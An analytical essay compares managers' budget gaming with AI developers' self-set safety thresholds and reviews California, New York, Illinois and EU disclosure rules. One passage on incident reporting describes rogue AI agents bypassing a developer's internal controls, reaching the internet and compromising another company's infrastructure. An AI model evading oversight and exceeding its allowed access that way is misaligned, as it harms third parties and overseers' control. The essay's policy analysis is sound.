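# Budget gaming by managers and what it predicts about AI developers' safety reports

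## What managers report upward and what AI developers report outward

Budget gaming means slanting forecasts, targets and requests for money when a company plans its next year. Senior executives at a large company don't know the individual businesses well enough to set the figures alone, so they ask the heads of divisions, factories and sales regions what is achievable and what it will cost. They use the answers to allocate money now and to judge the same managers a year later. A manager who expects this has a reason to promise little and ask for a lot. Accounting researchers and economists have studied budget gaming for decades, and one of them, Michael Jensen, argued that companies teach their managers to game budgets by paying bonuses for meeting them.

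AI developers now seem to be in much the same position. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic know more about their models than any regulator or investor does. They write many of the safety standards that outsiders then hold them to, and they run most of the tests. If managers in that position tend to skew their figures, regulators and investors might expect AI developers to do the same. But the finding about managers could fail to apply to developers, who may have different goals from managers and, on some questions of risk, may not know the true figure themselves.

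### A profit target and a danger threshold

Suppose a division head privately expects the division to earn $10 million next year and will get a bonus for meeting the budget. The division head proposes $8 million and mentions a soft market. Headquarters suspects some padding but cannot tell how much of the low figure is due to the market. They haggle and settle on $8.5 million, which makes the bonus almost certain.

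Suppose an AI developer is about to publish a commitment to withhold any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company defines "real help" as a certain score on a test it designed. The staff who write the commitment have seen how current models score on early versions of the test and can guess how the next model will score. They could set the threshold below that guess, which might delay the next release, or comfortably above it, which would not. Readers see the threshold but not the early scores.

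Economists have terms that fit both cases. The *principal* is the party that relies on a report, such as headquarters, a regulator or an investor. The *agent* is the better-informed party that makes the report, here the division head or the developer. *Private information* is what the agent knows about costs, abilities or risks and the principal does not, here the division head's expected $10 million or the developer's early scores. A *self-set target* is a standard that the agent proposes or writes and then has to meet.

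*Budgetary slack* is the gap between what a manager reports and what the manager privately expects. For a target, slack equals the expected result minus the target, so the division head proposed $2 million of slack and kept $1.5 million. For a cost, slack equals the amount requested minus the expected cost, so a manager who expects to spend $5 million and asks for $6 million has built in $1 million of slack.

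Slack depends on belief, so a forecast that turns out far too low contains no slack if the manager believed it. An outsider who sees only the forecast and the outcome, whether from a manager or an AI developer, cannot tell an honest mistake from deliberate padding. An easy profit target is a low one, but an easy danger threshold for an AI model is a high one, because the developer wants the model to stay under it.

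### Setting, asking and reporting

Managers and developers both do three separate things that the word "gaming" tends to run together.

- **Setting the target.** The division head proposes a profit figure. The developer writes the threshold at which it must add safeguards or stop.
- **Requesting resources.** The division head asks for staff and equipment. The developer tells investors, utilities and governments how much computing power, electricity and money it needs.
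- **Reporting the result.** The division head reports what the division earned. The developer reports how the model scored and what went wrong in use.

A division head has wide freedom in proposing next year's profit target but much less in reporting last year's profit, since accountants will check the books. A manager who sets an easy target may therefore still report the result accurately. Evidence that managers set easy targets is, on its own, weak evidence that developers misreport test scores.

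### What developers publish and what they file in private

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer publishes which AI risks it tests for, the level of risk at which it acts, and how it acts. The developer sets its targets in this document. The large developers began publishing frameworks before any law required them to.

AI developers report safety test results in the *system card*, a report they publish with a model. Even a plain score there can depend on a choice by the developer. OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, so the model sometimes declined tasks meant to test its abilities. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It accepted the risk of overstating the model's dangerous abilities in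 order not to miss them. A manager who pads a budget errs in their own favor, whereas this choice could make OpenAI's model look more dangerous than it was. However, this is only one choice in one document, and OpenAI made it itself.

Other reports go to governments and are mostly not made public. *Incident reports* describe things that have already gone wrong. *Summaries of risk from internal use* cover models that the developer runs inside the company, sometimes before anyone outside has access. One worry is that such a model could evade the company's oversight. California exempts both kinds of document from its public records law, so the public can't check them.

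AI developers partly decide what counts as an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly depends on whether there was death, injury or catastrophic harm. An escape that injures nobody and does limited damage qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, did so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Somebody at the company has to decide whether a case meets that definition before the company reports it.

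Companies that sell shares to the public must inform investors through *securities filings* with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. That duty protects shareholders and does not cover every alarming test result. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can pursue a company for deceptive safety claims, but someone must first suspect that the claims are false.

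### The legal duties

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a large developer must write, publish and comply with its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines the thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the legislature let the companies set those thresholds. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.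 A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do so in a system card. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Summaries of risk from internal use go to the same office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

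SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law. The ban fits the reporting of results much better than the setting of targets. A developer could break it by wrongly claiming that its model scored below the threshold, but setting a high threshold is hard to call a false statement unless the developer also misdescribes its reasons.

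Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and repeats most of California's wording. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the act, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred. Some smaller differences affect self-set targets. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and a developer needs the state office's agreement to depart from quarterly internal-use summaries. The office can also add reporting requirements by rule. Fines reach $1 million for a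 first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier version of the act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, and publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028. The incident deadline and the fines match New York's. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, notes that no other state had imposed this requirement.

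The European Union relies more on the regulator's own powers. Its AI Act has bound providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The Act's *Article 91* lets officials demand a provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets them test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can extend to source code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

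| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies by type of incident, under a voluntary code |
| Outside check on the developer's reports | No audit or state testing | No audit or state testing | Yearly independent audit | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
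| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Office has strong formal powers but plans to start with technical talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves compulsion for cases where they fall short.

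The EU still allows self-set targets. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes well beyond current industry practice. Martino Lena objects that the code asks providers to justify the level of risk they accept but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. So even an official with full access to a model may be assessing it against the provider's own criteria.

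### Trust but verify

SB 53 lets companies write the standards it holds them to, an approach known as "trust but verify" after a phrase in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which preceded the act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi, lead writer Scott Singer and eleven others, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who write detailed rules early may be left with bad ones as the technology changes, but if they wait until the risks are clear, the harm may come first. Companies have much of the expertise that could resolve this dilemma, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what the disclosures reveal.

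The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Headquarters has much the same reason for asking a division head to propose the budget. The division head knows the business and can propose a better figure than headquarters could, even if it includes some padding.

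SB 53 gives AI developers a version of the incentive that leads managers to pad their budgets. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A more precise and demanding framework can be breached in more ways, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer a vague one. But developers have to publish their frameworks, while few division heads have to defend their budgets to the public. Publication discourages vagueness because rivals, researchers and journalists can compare one framework with others, and the 30-day rule makes it awkward to weaken a framework quietly.

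It is unclear how much California can verify what developers report. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model or order an audit. Its most useful check may be its whistleblower protection for employees who work on critical safety risks, since they are the people most likely to have seen the early scores. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. The act directs officials to consider "external verifiability" only when they reconsider which companies and models the law should cover.

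## Why managers set easy targets

How much a manager gains from agreeing to an easy target depends on how the company pays. Many companies pay a bonus that jumps once the manager reaches the budget. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), Michael Jensen traces budget gaming to that jump and to other kinks in the pay formula, rather than to budgets themselves. On this view, companies could keep their budgets and remove most of the temptation by changing the pay formula.

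### A bonus that jumps

In the typical scheme, a manager earns only a fixed salary until performance reaches a hurdle, about 80 percent of the budget. The manager then collects a bonus that grows with performance up to a cap, often 120 percent of the budget. A manager who negotiates a lower budget therefore lowers both the hurdle and the cap. The division head who expected $10 million and settled on a budget of $8.5 million would have lowered the hurdle from $8 million to $6.8 million before the year began.

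After that, the manager's best move depends on how the year is going. A manager just short of the hurdle will try to bring sales forward and put off expenses. Jensen describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who needed to book sales in a particular quarter, before the machines were finished. They shipped the incomplete machines from their plant in England to the Netherlands and finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer. The managers earned their bonus, but the high cost of doing this reduced the company's profit.

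A manager with no hope of reaching the hurdle does the reverse. He loses the bonus whether he misses by a little or a lot, so he benefits from taking next year's expenses now and starting the new year ahead. Jensen watched executives at a durable goods manufacturer do both within a few months. In September they announced that prices would rise 10 percent on January 2, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. By November they saw they would miss their bonus targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Managers close to the cap also have a reason to push profit into next year, because profit above the cap doesn't increase this year's bonus.

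Superiors expect managers to set low targets, so they ask for more than they think possible. At one company Jensen describes, business unit heads submitted forecasts that were safe but not low enough to infuriate the chief executive. The forecasts never added up to the profit Wall Street analysts expected. The chief executive and the unit heads then haggled over the gap, and the better negotiators took on less of it. Over five years, the only planned figure the company ever hit was net income. Revenues and expenses missed the plan by at least 10 percent.

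Other departments have to plan with these figures. At a large beverage company, a regional sales vice president forecast low demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed it, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product during the holiday season.

### What a lower target is worth

Suppose a factory manager expects to produce 100 units next year, but actual output depends partly on luck. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so it falls between 90 and 110 in about two years out of three. The manager earns $100,000 for reaching the target and nothing for missing it.

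With an honest target of 100, the manager succeeds half the time and earns an average bonus of $50,000. If headquarters accepts a target of 90, the chance of success rises to about 84 percent and the average bonus to about $84,000. Ten units of slack are therefore worth about $34,000 a year to the manager.

| Target | Chance of meeting it | Average bonus | Gain to the manager from one more unit of expected output |
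|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| 92 | 79% | $79,000 | $2,800 |
| 90 | 84% | $84,000 | $2,300 |
| 87 | 90% | $90,000 | $1,600 |

The manager could also honestly reach an 84 percent chance of meeting the target, by keeping it at 100 and raising expected output to 110. That would require improving the factory's output by 10 percent, while negotiating a target of 90 takes a few meetings.

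Headquarters pays more for the easy target and gets less effort, as the last column shows. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* (Artz, Böke and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with the same structure. A bonus for meeting a target motivates people most when the target equals the performance they expect, because a little extra effort then does the most to raise their odds of meeting it. If the target is very easy or nearly impossible, extra effort hardly changes those odds.

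The $34,000 figure applies to a manager who cares only about the average bonus. A risk-averse manager will value the low target more, because it also makes their income more certain. In a 1985 laboratory experiment on budgeting, S. Mark Young found that people who helped set their own standards built slack into them, and that risk-averse people built in more.

The same arithmetic applies outside factories, to anyone who can influence where a threshold is set and who faces a sharp consequence on one side of it. An AI developer is in this position when its own safety threshold could delay a release.

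### How easy real targets are

*The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, a 1989 field study by Merchant and Manzoni, covered 54 profit centres in 12 corporations. A profit centre is a unit that a company judges by its own profit. Most of the 54 had budget targets that they could expect to meet in eight or nine years out of ten. Most management accounting textbooks recommended much harder targets that managers would meet less than half the time.

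For the factory manager, an 80 percent chance of success means a target of about 92, and a 90 percent chance means about 87. If the factory is typical, the corporations in the study accepted targets 8 to 13 percent below what their managers expected to deliver. That gap depends on how much luck affects output, and with a standard deviation of 5 it would be half as large for the same odds.

Later studies found much harder targets. For *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (2012), Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues surveyed executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 666 companies and business units in mid-2009. On average, the executives gave themselves a 49 percent chance of meeting that year's earnings target, and 54 percent of the companies and units had missed their 2008 target. The recession probably explains much of this. In a smaller survey from 2005, executives with a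 positive earnings target put their chances at 64 percent on average, compared with 52 percent for the same group in 2009.

At the European clothing retailer that Artz and colleagues studied, sales staff met their monthly targets only 43 percent of the time. Corporate staff set those targets once a year, and everyone in a store had the same one, adjusted for contracted hours. Easy targets are common but not universal. How easy targets are depends on the economy and may also depend on whether the people who have to meet them had a say in setting them, though the evidence for this second factor is weak because it comes from comparing such different companies.

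### Cheating to reach a target

The jump in pay at a target may tempt people to distort their results, but a target bonus doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating than a flat rate per unit. Someone two units short of a target can collect the whole bonus with a small lie, and has no reason to exaggerate further. On a flat rate, each extra unit a person falsely claims earns them a little more, so there is no natural place to stop. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon model people who weigh the money against their guilt. Either scheme can produce more cheating in their model, depending on how guilt grows with the size of the lie.

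They therefore ran an experiment with 158 business and economics students at a Canadian university. In each of seven paid rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters. One group earned $0.40 per word. Another earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words. The last group competed in a tournament and earned $3.60 for each round in which they scored at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

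Another student checked each workbook, but the owner got it back, could overrule the checker, and filled in the final score. The students then put their workbooks, without names, into a box and collected money based on the score they reported. They did not know that each student had a unique set of letters in a final unpaid round, which the researchers used to match the workbooks with the claims.

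| | Pay per word | Target bonus | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per student | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Falsely claimed words per student | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students who over-claimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

The target group claimed almost three times as many false words as the group paid per word, and its members were more likely to cheat the closer they were to nine words. The differences in real output were too small to distinguish from chance. Cadsby and colleagues noticed that about a quarter of the target group's active over-claims, those in which a student overruled a correct checker, earned no money. When they excluded those and allowed for the rounds in which cheating could pay, the gap was still large but only borderline statistically significant. The student who cheated most was paid per word and invented 38 words, nearly half of that group's total.

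This is good evidence for half of Jensen's account, that people distort their results. It doesn't test the other half, that they bargain for easy targets, because the researchers fixed the target at nine words. Experiments on cost-padding, where people report a cost that only they know, come closer to a budget negotiation. There was also no audit, and the students had little reason to fear one. A division head's accounts are harder to falsify than a word count on an unsigned sheet, so the effect may differ in size at companies, even if its direction is the same.

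### The ratchet effect

If a manager negotiates a target of 90 and then produces 110, headquarters learns that 90 was too low and will probably set a higher target next year. This tendency of good results to bring harder targets later is called the *ratchet effect*, and it gives people a reason to hold back. To keep the slack, the manager may have to hide it by producing less or delaying sales.

The economist Martin Weitzman set out the logic in 1980. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, adapt it to salespeople who earn a commission *b* for every unit they sell above a goal. Selling one more unit this month earns *b*. But it also raises next month's goal by *r* units, which costs the salesperson *b* × *r* in commission next month. Someone who values next month's money at a fraction *d* of this month's will therefore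 see the reward for the extra unit as

*b* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

If goals don't depend on past sales, *r* is zero and the salesperson keeps the full commission. At the company the researchers studied, the average *r* was 0.62. A patient salesperson there would have kept only about 38 percent of the commission on an extra sale and lost the rest to next month's harder goal.

The company was CCU, the largest producer and distributor of beverages in Chile. Until August 2016, supervisors in some of its sales units set goals as they saw fit. Some raised a salesperson's goal steeply after a good month, while others barely raised it. CCU then merged the units into a central sales division, which calculated everyone's goal with one published formula based on past sales. The formula still ratcheted goals, but equally for everyone, so salespeople faced less ratcheting if their supervisors had been the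 harshest and more if their supervisors had been lenient.

Bojilov and colleagues compared how sales changed for about 320 salespeople who had worked under different supervisors. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by about 19 percent. They estimate that removing all ratcheting by supervisors would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but call this an upper bound because no company could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever.

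The researchers tested for several other changes that came with the reorganisation, but they could not rule out every alternative explanation. When they compared supervisors before the reorganisation, the difference in sales was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Other evidence from inside the company supports their interpretation. In a document from wage negotiations, union leaders called CCU's goal-setting a "brake on sales".

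Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, also found that retail store managers who were doing well after three quarters cut back their sales activity in the last one. Those who cut back were more likely to beat their target the following year.

Other workers hardly respond to the ratchet at all. *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, reports two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers whose future pay rates depended on their current output. Incentives strongly affected effort, but the ratchet effect was very small. The published version, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision* (2025), explains that complicated schemes hide some incentives from workers, who then work harder than a fully rational person would. Bojilov and colleagues note that the warehouse workers were new, while CCU's salespeople had had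 years to learn how their goals moved. Senior managers who negotiate a budget every year are more like the salespeople.

Superiors can also choose not to raise a target after a manager beats it. Across their whole sample, Indjejikian and colleagues found little sign that companies raised earnings targets after a good year. Profitable companies and units rarely raised the target after beating it, and often lowered it after a miss. Executives in the more profitable half who had met their 2008 target typically gave themselves a 70 percent chance of meeting the next one, compared with 40 percent for executives in the less profitable half who had missed theirs. The researchers interpret this as a kind of promise that managers who perform well will keep a comfortable target, which gives them less reason to hide what they can do.

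### When superiors want easy targets

If headquarters deliberately leaves successful managers with easy targets, an easy target is poor evidence that anyone deceived headquarters. The managers in Merchant and Manzoni's study defended their targets, saying that meeting them was still a considerable challenge and that achievable targets improved corporate reporting, resource planning and control. People with comfortable targets have an interest in saying this, but the planning argument is sound. Suppose a company has five divisions whose results are independent. If each has a 50 percent chance of meeting its budget, all five will do so in about 3 percent of years. If each has a 90 percent chance, that rises to 59 percent. A chief executive who has to promise investors a total would reasonably prefer the easier budgets.

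Companies have other reasons to leave some slack. Artz and colleagues found that sales staff who kept missing their targets were more likely to quit, so a company that fears losing people may prefer targets they can meet. They also report, from a review of earlier research, that slack can help creative work and trust between managers and employees. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, suggests that diversified companies may tolerate slack deliberately because it leaves top management with less information to process.

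Removing slack can also do harm. Van der Stede (2000), in *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, studied business units where superiors judged managers mainly on whether they met the budget. Units with tighter controls had less slack, but managers with less slack focused more on short-term results. Managers of more profitable units had looser controls, more slack and a longer-term focus. These are correlations, and profitability may simply make it easier for managers to be patient. Still, they fit what happened at Toshiba, which Van der Stede later used as an illustration. Toshiba's chief executive resigned in 2015 after an inquiry found that the company had inflated its profits under pressure from above to meet increasingly unrealistic targets.

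Jensen tells a similar story about a new chief executive who was furious about easy budgets and insisted on ambitious ones, but left the bonus formula almost unchanged. Managers lobbied for smaller shares of the new targets. When they saw that they would miss them, they stopped trying to meet them that year and waited for easier targets. The chief executive found out at the last minute and lost the job.

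Whether an easy target amounts to gaming depends largely on what the superior knew. Headquarters may set the same target of 90 because it sees the slack and accepts it in exchange for reliable plans, or because it believes 90 is the best the factory can do. When an AI developer's safety threshold is easy to meet, it is harder to assume that the state knew this and agreed to it, because California officials don't negotiate the threshold.

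### Taking the target out of pay

Jensen proposes a bonus that rises by the same amount with each additional unit of performance, regardless of the budget. If the factory manager earns $500 per unit, the average bonus is $50,000 whether the budget is set at 90 or 100 units, so the manager gains nothing by understating what the factory can produce. The manager can then give headquarters an honest forecast, which headquarters can use for planning. Other economists have proposed bonus formulas that reward accurate forecasts, but Jensen would remove the forecast from pay altogether.

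But $500 a unit is a weak incentive. Under the honest target of 100, one more unit of expected output was worth about $4,000 to the manager. Headquarters could match that by paying $4,000 for every unit above 87.5, which also costs $50,000 on average. But output would fall below 87.5 in about one year in ten, and the manager would then owe the company money. If headquarters forgives the debt, the bonus stops falling at zero, and a manager in a bad year again has a reason to make it worse. Jensen proposes a bonus bank, which pays out each bonus over several years and deducts negative bonuses from the balance.

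Headquarters also has to decide where the line starts. If it asks the manager what to expect, and the manager says 90, it might start the line at 77.5 instead of 87.5. The manager would gain $40,000 a year, which is more than the slack was worth under the old bonus. Straight-line pay removes the reward for a low forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect the line. To prevent this, Jensen recommends fixing the lines several years ahead, from long-term projections, and never moving them in response to results, though he concedes that there is probably no perfect solution.

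Straight-line pay also doesn't stop people from lying about results, as the student with 38 invented words showed. Jensen accepts that companies would still need good controls and heavy penalties. He also cites an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which people lied about their performance 34.8 percent of the time when they were close to a goal that carried no money. The rate was 48 percent when there was a reward, and 14.8 percent when people were told only to do their best. So a company that keeps targets for motivation but takes them out of pay should still expect some gaming.

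There is little evidence of how much companies lose to gaming, and Jensen admits he knew of no good overall estimate. His best source was Donald Roy, a sociologist who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how he and his co-workers held back their output. Roy estimated in 1952 that ending this would raise the shop's productivity by between 33 and 150 percent. Jensen infers possible gains of 50 to 100 percent wherever such schemes exist, but one shop is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

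Research on goal-setting gives companies a reason to keep their targets. In a review that Jensen quotes, the psychologist Edwin Locke counted more than 500 studies, about 90 percent of which found that goals improved performance. One survey put the average improvement in real organisations at 16 percent. Jensen replies that most of these studies left out the harm from gaming, and that laboratory sessions are too short for people to learn to game a target. A target is worth having only if the extra performance outweighs the damage from bad forecasts and distorted results. Jensen guessed that it usually doesn't, but had no good statistics to prove it.

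Locke and Jensen disagree less than this suggests, since Locke also recommended using goals to motivate people while paying them for performance. Cadsby and colleagues' experiment with students gives Jensen some support, because the target bonus produced more cheating and no clear gain in output, but the task lasted only minutes. Artz and colleagues had daily sales for 511 retail employees over six years, and they used the weather to separate the effect of the target from the quality of the employee. Bad weather brought more shoppers into the stores and could make an unreachable monthly target attainable again. When it did, employees sold more for the rest of the month.

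The benefit was real but uneven. Thirty percent of the way through the month, 65 percent of the targets were still challenging but achievable. Ninety percent of the way through, only 23 percent were, and the other employees had either secured the bonus or lost hope of earning it. Because head office set the targets, the result is evidence for giving people demanding targets, but not for letting them set their own.

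## Why managers ask for more than they need

Jensen's straight-line bonus would remove the reward for a low target, but managers would still have reasons to ask for too much money. If a manager's pay rises with output, the manager gains from extra staff and equipment as long as someone else pays for them. Managers also want a reserve in case costs rise, and some like having money left over for perks. *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) cites a 1973 study by Onsi in which 80 percent of middle managers said they bargained for slack. Top managers said they had at least a rough idea of how much slack their budgets contained.

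With only a rough idea of the total, headquarters doesn't know which requests to cut. If it cuts all of them by 10 percent, managers will learn to ask for enough extra to offset the cut, and it will hurt only those who asked for what they needed.

### A ceiling on requests

Antle and Eppen (1985) worked out a better response in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*. They wanted to explain why companies leave slack in some budgets but refuse to fund other projects that would be profitable, and why companies often require projects to return more than the market rate of interest. Their model attributes all of this to private information.

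In the model, headquarters and a manager both know what the manager's project will earn and the range its cost will fall in, but only the manager learns the actual cost. The manager asks for a sum and keeps whatever the project doesn't use. Headquarters can't check the cost, but it can announce a ceiling in advance and refuse every request above it.

Suppose a project will bring in $1,600 and cost between $1,000 and $1,500, with every figure in that range equally likely. The project is always worth doing, and its average cost is $1,250, so its average profit is $350. If headquarters funds every request, a manager who cares only about money will always ask for $1,500. Headquarters then keeps $100, and the manager keeps an average of $250.

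Now suppose headquarters sets a ceiling of $1,300. A manager whose cost is below that asks for exactly $1,300, and one whose cost is above it has to drop the project. The cost is below the ceiling 60 percent of the time, and headquarters earns $300 each time, or $180 on average. The manager's slack averages $90. The other 40 percent of the time, the company gives up a project that would have earned about $200, so refusals cost it $80 on average.

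For any ceiling *k* in this range, headquarters can expect to earn

(1,600 − *k*) × (*k* − 1,000) / 500.

The first bracket is the profit on each project that headquarters funds. The rest is the chance that the cost is low enough for the project to go ahead. A lower ceiling increases the profit per project but reduces the number of projects that go ahead, and the best compromise is a ceiling of $1,300.

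| Ceiling | Headquarters keeps | Manager's slack | Profit lost through refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $100 | $250 | $0 |
| $1,400 | $160 | $160 | $30 |
| $1,300 | $180 | $90 | $80 |
| $1,200 | $160 | $40 | $150 |
| $1,100 | $100 | $10 | $240 |

Each row adds up to $350. Headquarters can reduce the slack only by refusing more good projects, so even its best policy leaves some slack and turns down some good projects. The ceiling also explains why companies demand high returns. With a ceiling of $1,300, headquarters requires a return of at least 23 percent, although it would profit from any project that cost less than $1,600.

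Better information about the cost helps headquarters. *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit* (Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens, 2021) describes a later version of the model in which headquarters receives a rough signal of the cost. If headquarters in the example learned only whether the cost was above or below $1,250, it could set a different ceiling for each case and raise its average profit from $180 to about $236. Almost all of the gain would come from refusing fewer good projects, and the manager's slack would hardly change.

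The ceiling works only if managers believe headquarters will enforce it. A manager with a true cost of $1,400 can say so, and headquarters would earn $200 by approving the request. But once it has done so, managers with cheaper projects will ask for $1,400 too. One solution is to give the manager a fixed sum and let the manager decide whether to invest. In an experiment by Gillenkirch, this kind of delegation had particularly strong effects when headquarters was not bound by its announced budget.

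Slack may also benefit headquarters. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) point out in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* that a manager who hopes to keep some slack may search harder for a profitable project.

### How much people pad

Antle and Eppen's manager takes every dollar available. Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) tested whether real people do so in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*. They used what they called a trust contract, under which headquarters approves every request and the participant keeps the excess. They scored each request with the formula

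honesty = 1 − (request − true cost) / (highest possible request − true cost).

A participant with a true cost of $1,200 who could ask for up to $1,500 would get an honesty score of 1 for asking for $1,200, 0.5 for $1,350, and 0 for $1,500. Participants often asked for less than the maximum, although this cost them money. Evans and colleagues concluded that people value honesty as well as wealth. They also found signs that honesty depends on how the contract divides the surplus between the manager and the company.

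Later researchers reused the contract and the score, and some found very little honesty. For *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty* (2019), Church, Kuang and Liu recruited 81 American undergraduates and assigned them costs between $1,000 and $1,500, the same range as in the example above. Each student made six requests to an imaginary headquarters. The researchers then picked one round at random and paid the student $5 plus 10 percent of the slack in that round, so always asking for the maximum added about $25 on average.

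Some students asked for dollars. Others asked for pounds of steel, which headquarters knew cost $1 a pound, so the sums at stake were the same. The researchers also paid some students in cash and others in tokens that the students exchanged for cash in another room.

| Average honesty score | Paid in cash | Paid in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for pounds of steel | 0.26 (19 students) | 0.12 (24 students) |
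| Asked for dollars | 0.07 (21 students) | 0.12 (17 students) |

Church and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that writing down a dollar figure made students think about their own gain, while tokens made it easier to excuse the padding. But the groups are very small. One completely honest student adds about 0.05 to the average of a group of 19, so four such students could account for the whole gap between 0.26 and 0.07. The main statistical test reached the usual 5 percent level only because the researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test. It is safer to conclude that students in all four groups took most of what they could get, with group averages between 74 and 93 percent.

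Few theories of pure self-interest would predict that people pad their budgets by less than they could. One explanation, which Church and colleagues draw from Brüggen and Luft (2011) and others, is that each further exaggeration feels worse than the last, while each extra dollar matters less. People therefore pad until the discomfort of exaggerating further would outweigh the value of the extra money.

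The score may not measure honesty alone. Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019) object in *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward* that padding takes money from someone else, so a person who doesn't mind lying may still limit padding out of fairness. The motive doesn't change how much headquarters loses, but it matters to anyone who wants to reduce padding, because an appeal to honesty will not move someone who cares only about a fair split.

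If managers are partly honest, headquarters has a reason to loosen its ceiling, but not to abolish it. Suppose managers take only half of the slack available to them, a score of 0.5, with or without a ceiling. In the example, headquarters would then earn $225 by funding every request, $225 with a ceiling of $1,300, and $240 with a ceiling of $1,400. At the much lower scores in the 2019 experiment, the best ceiling would be between about $1,310 and $1,345, close to the best ceiling for managers with no scruples.

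### Sharing the gain with colleagues

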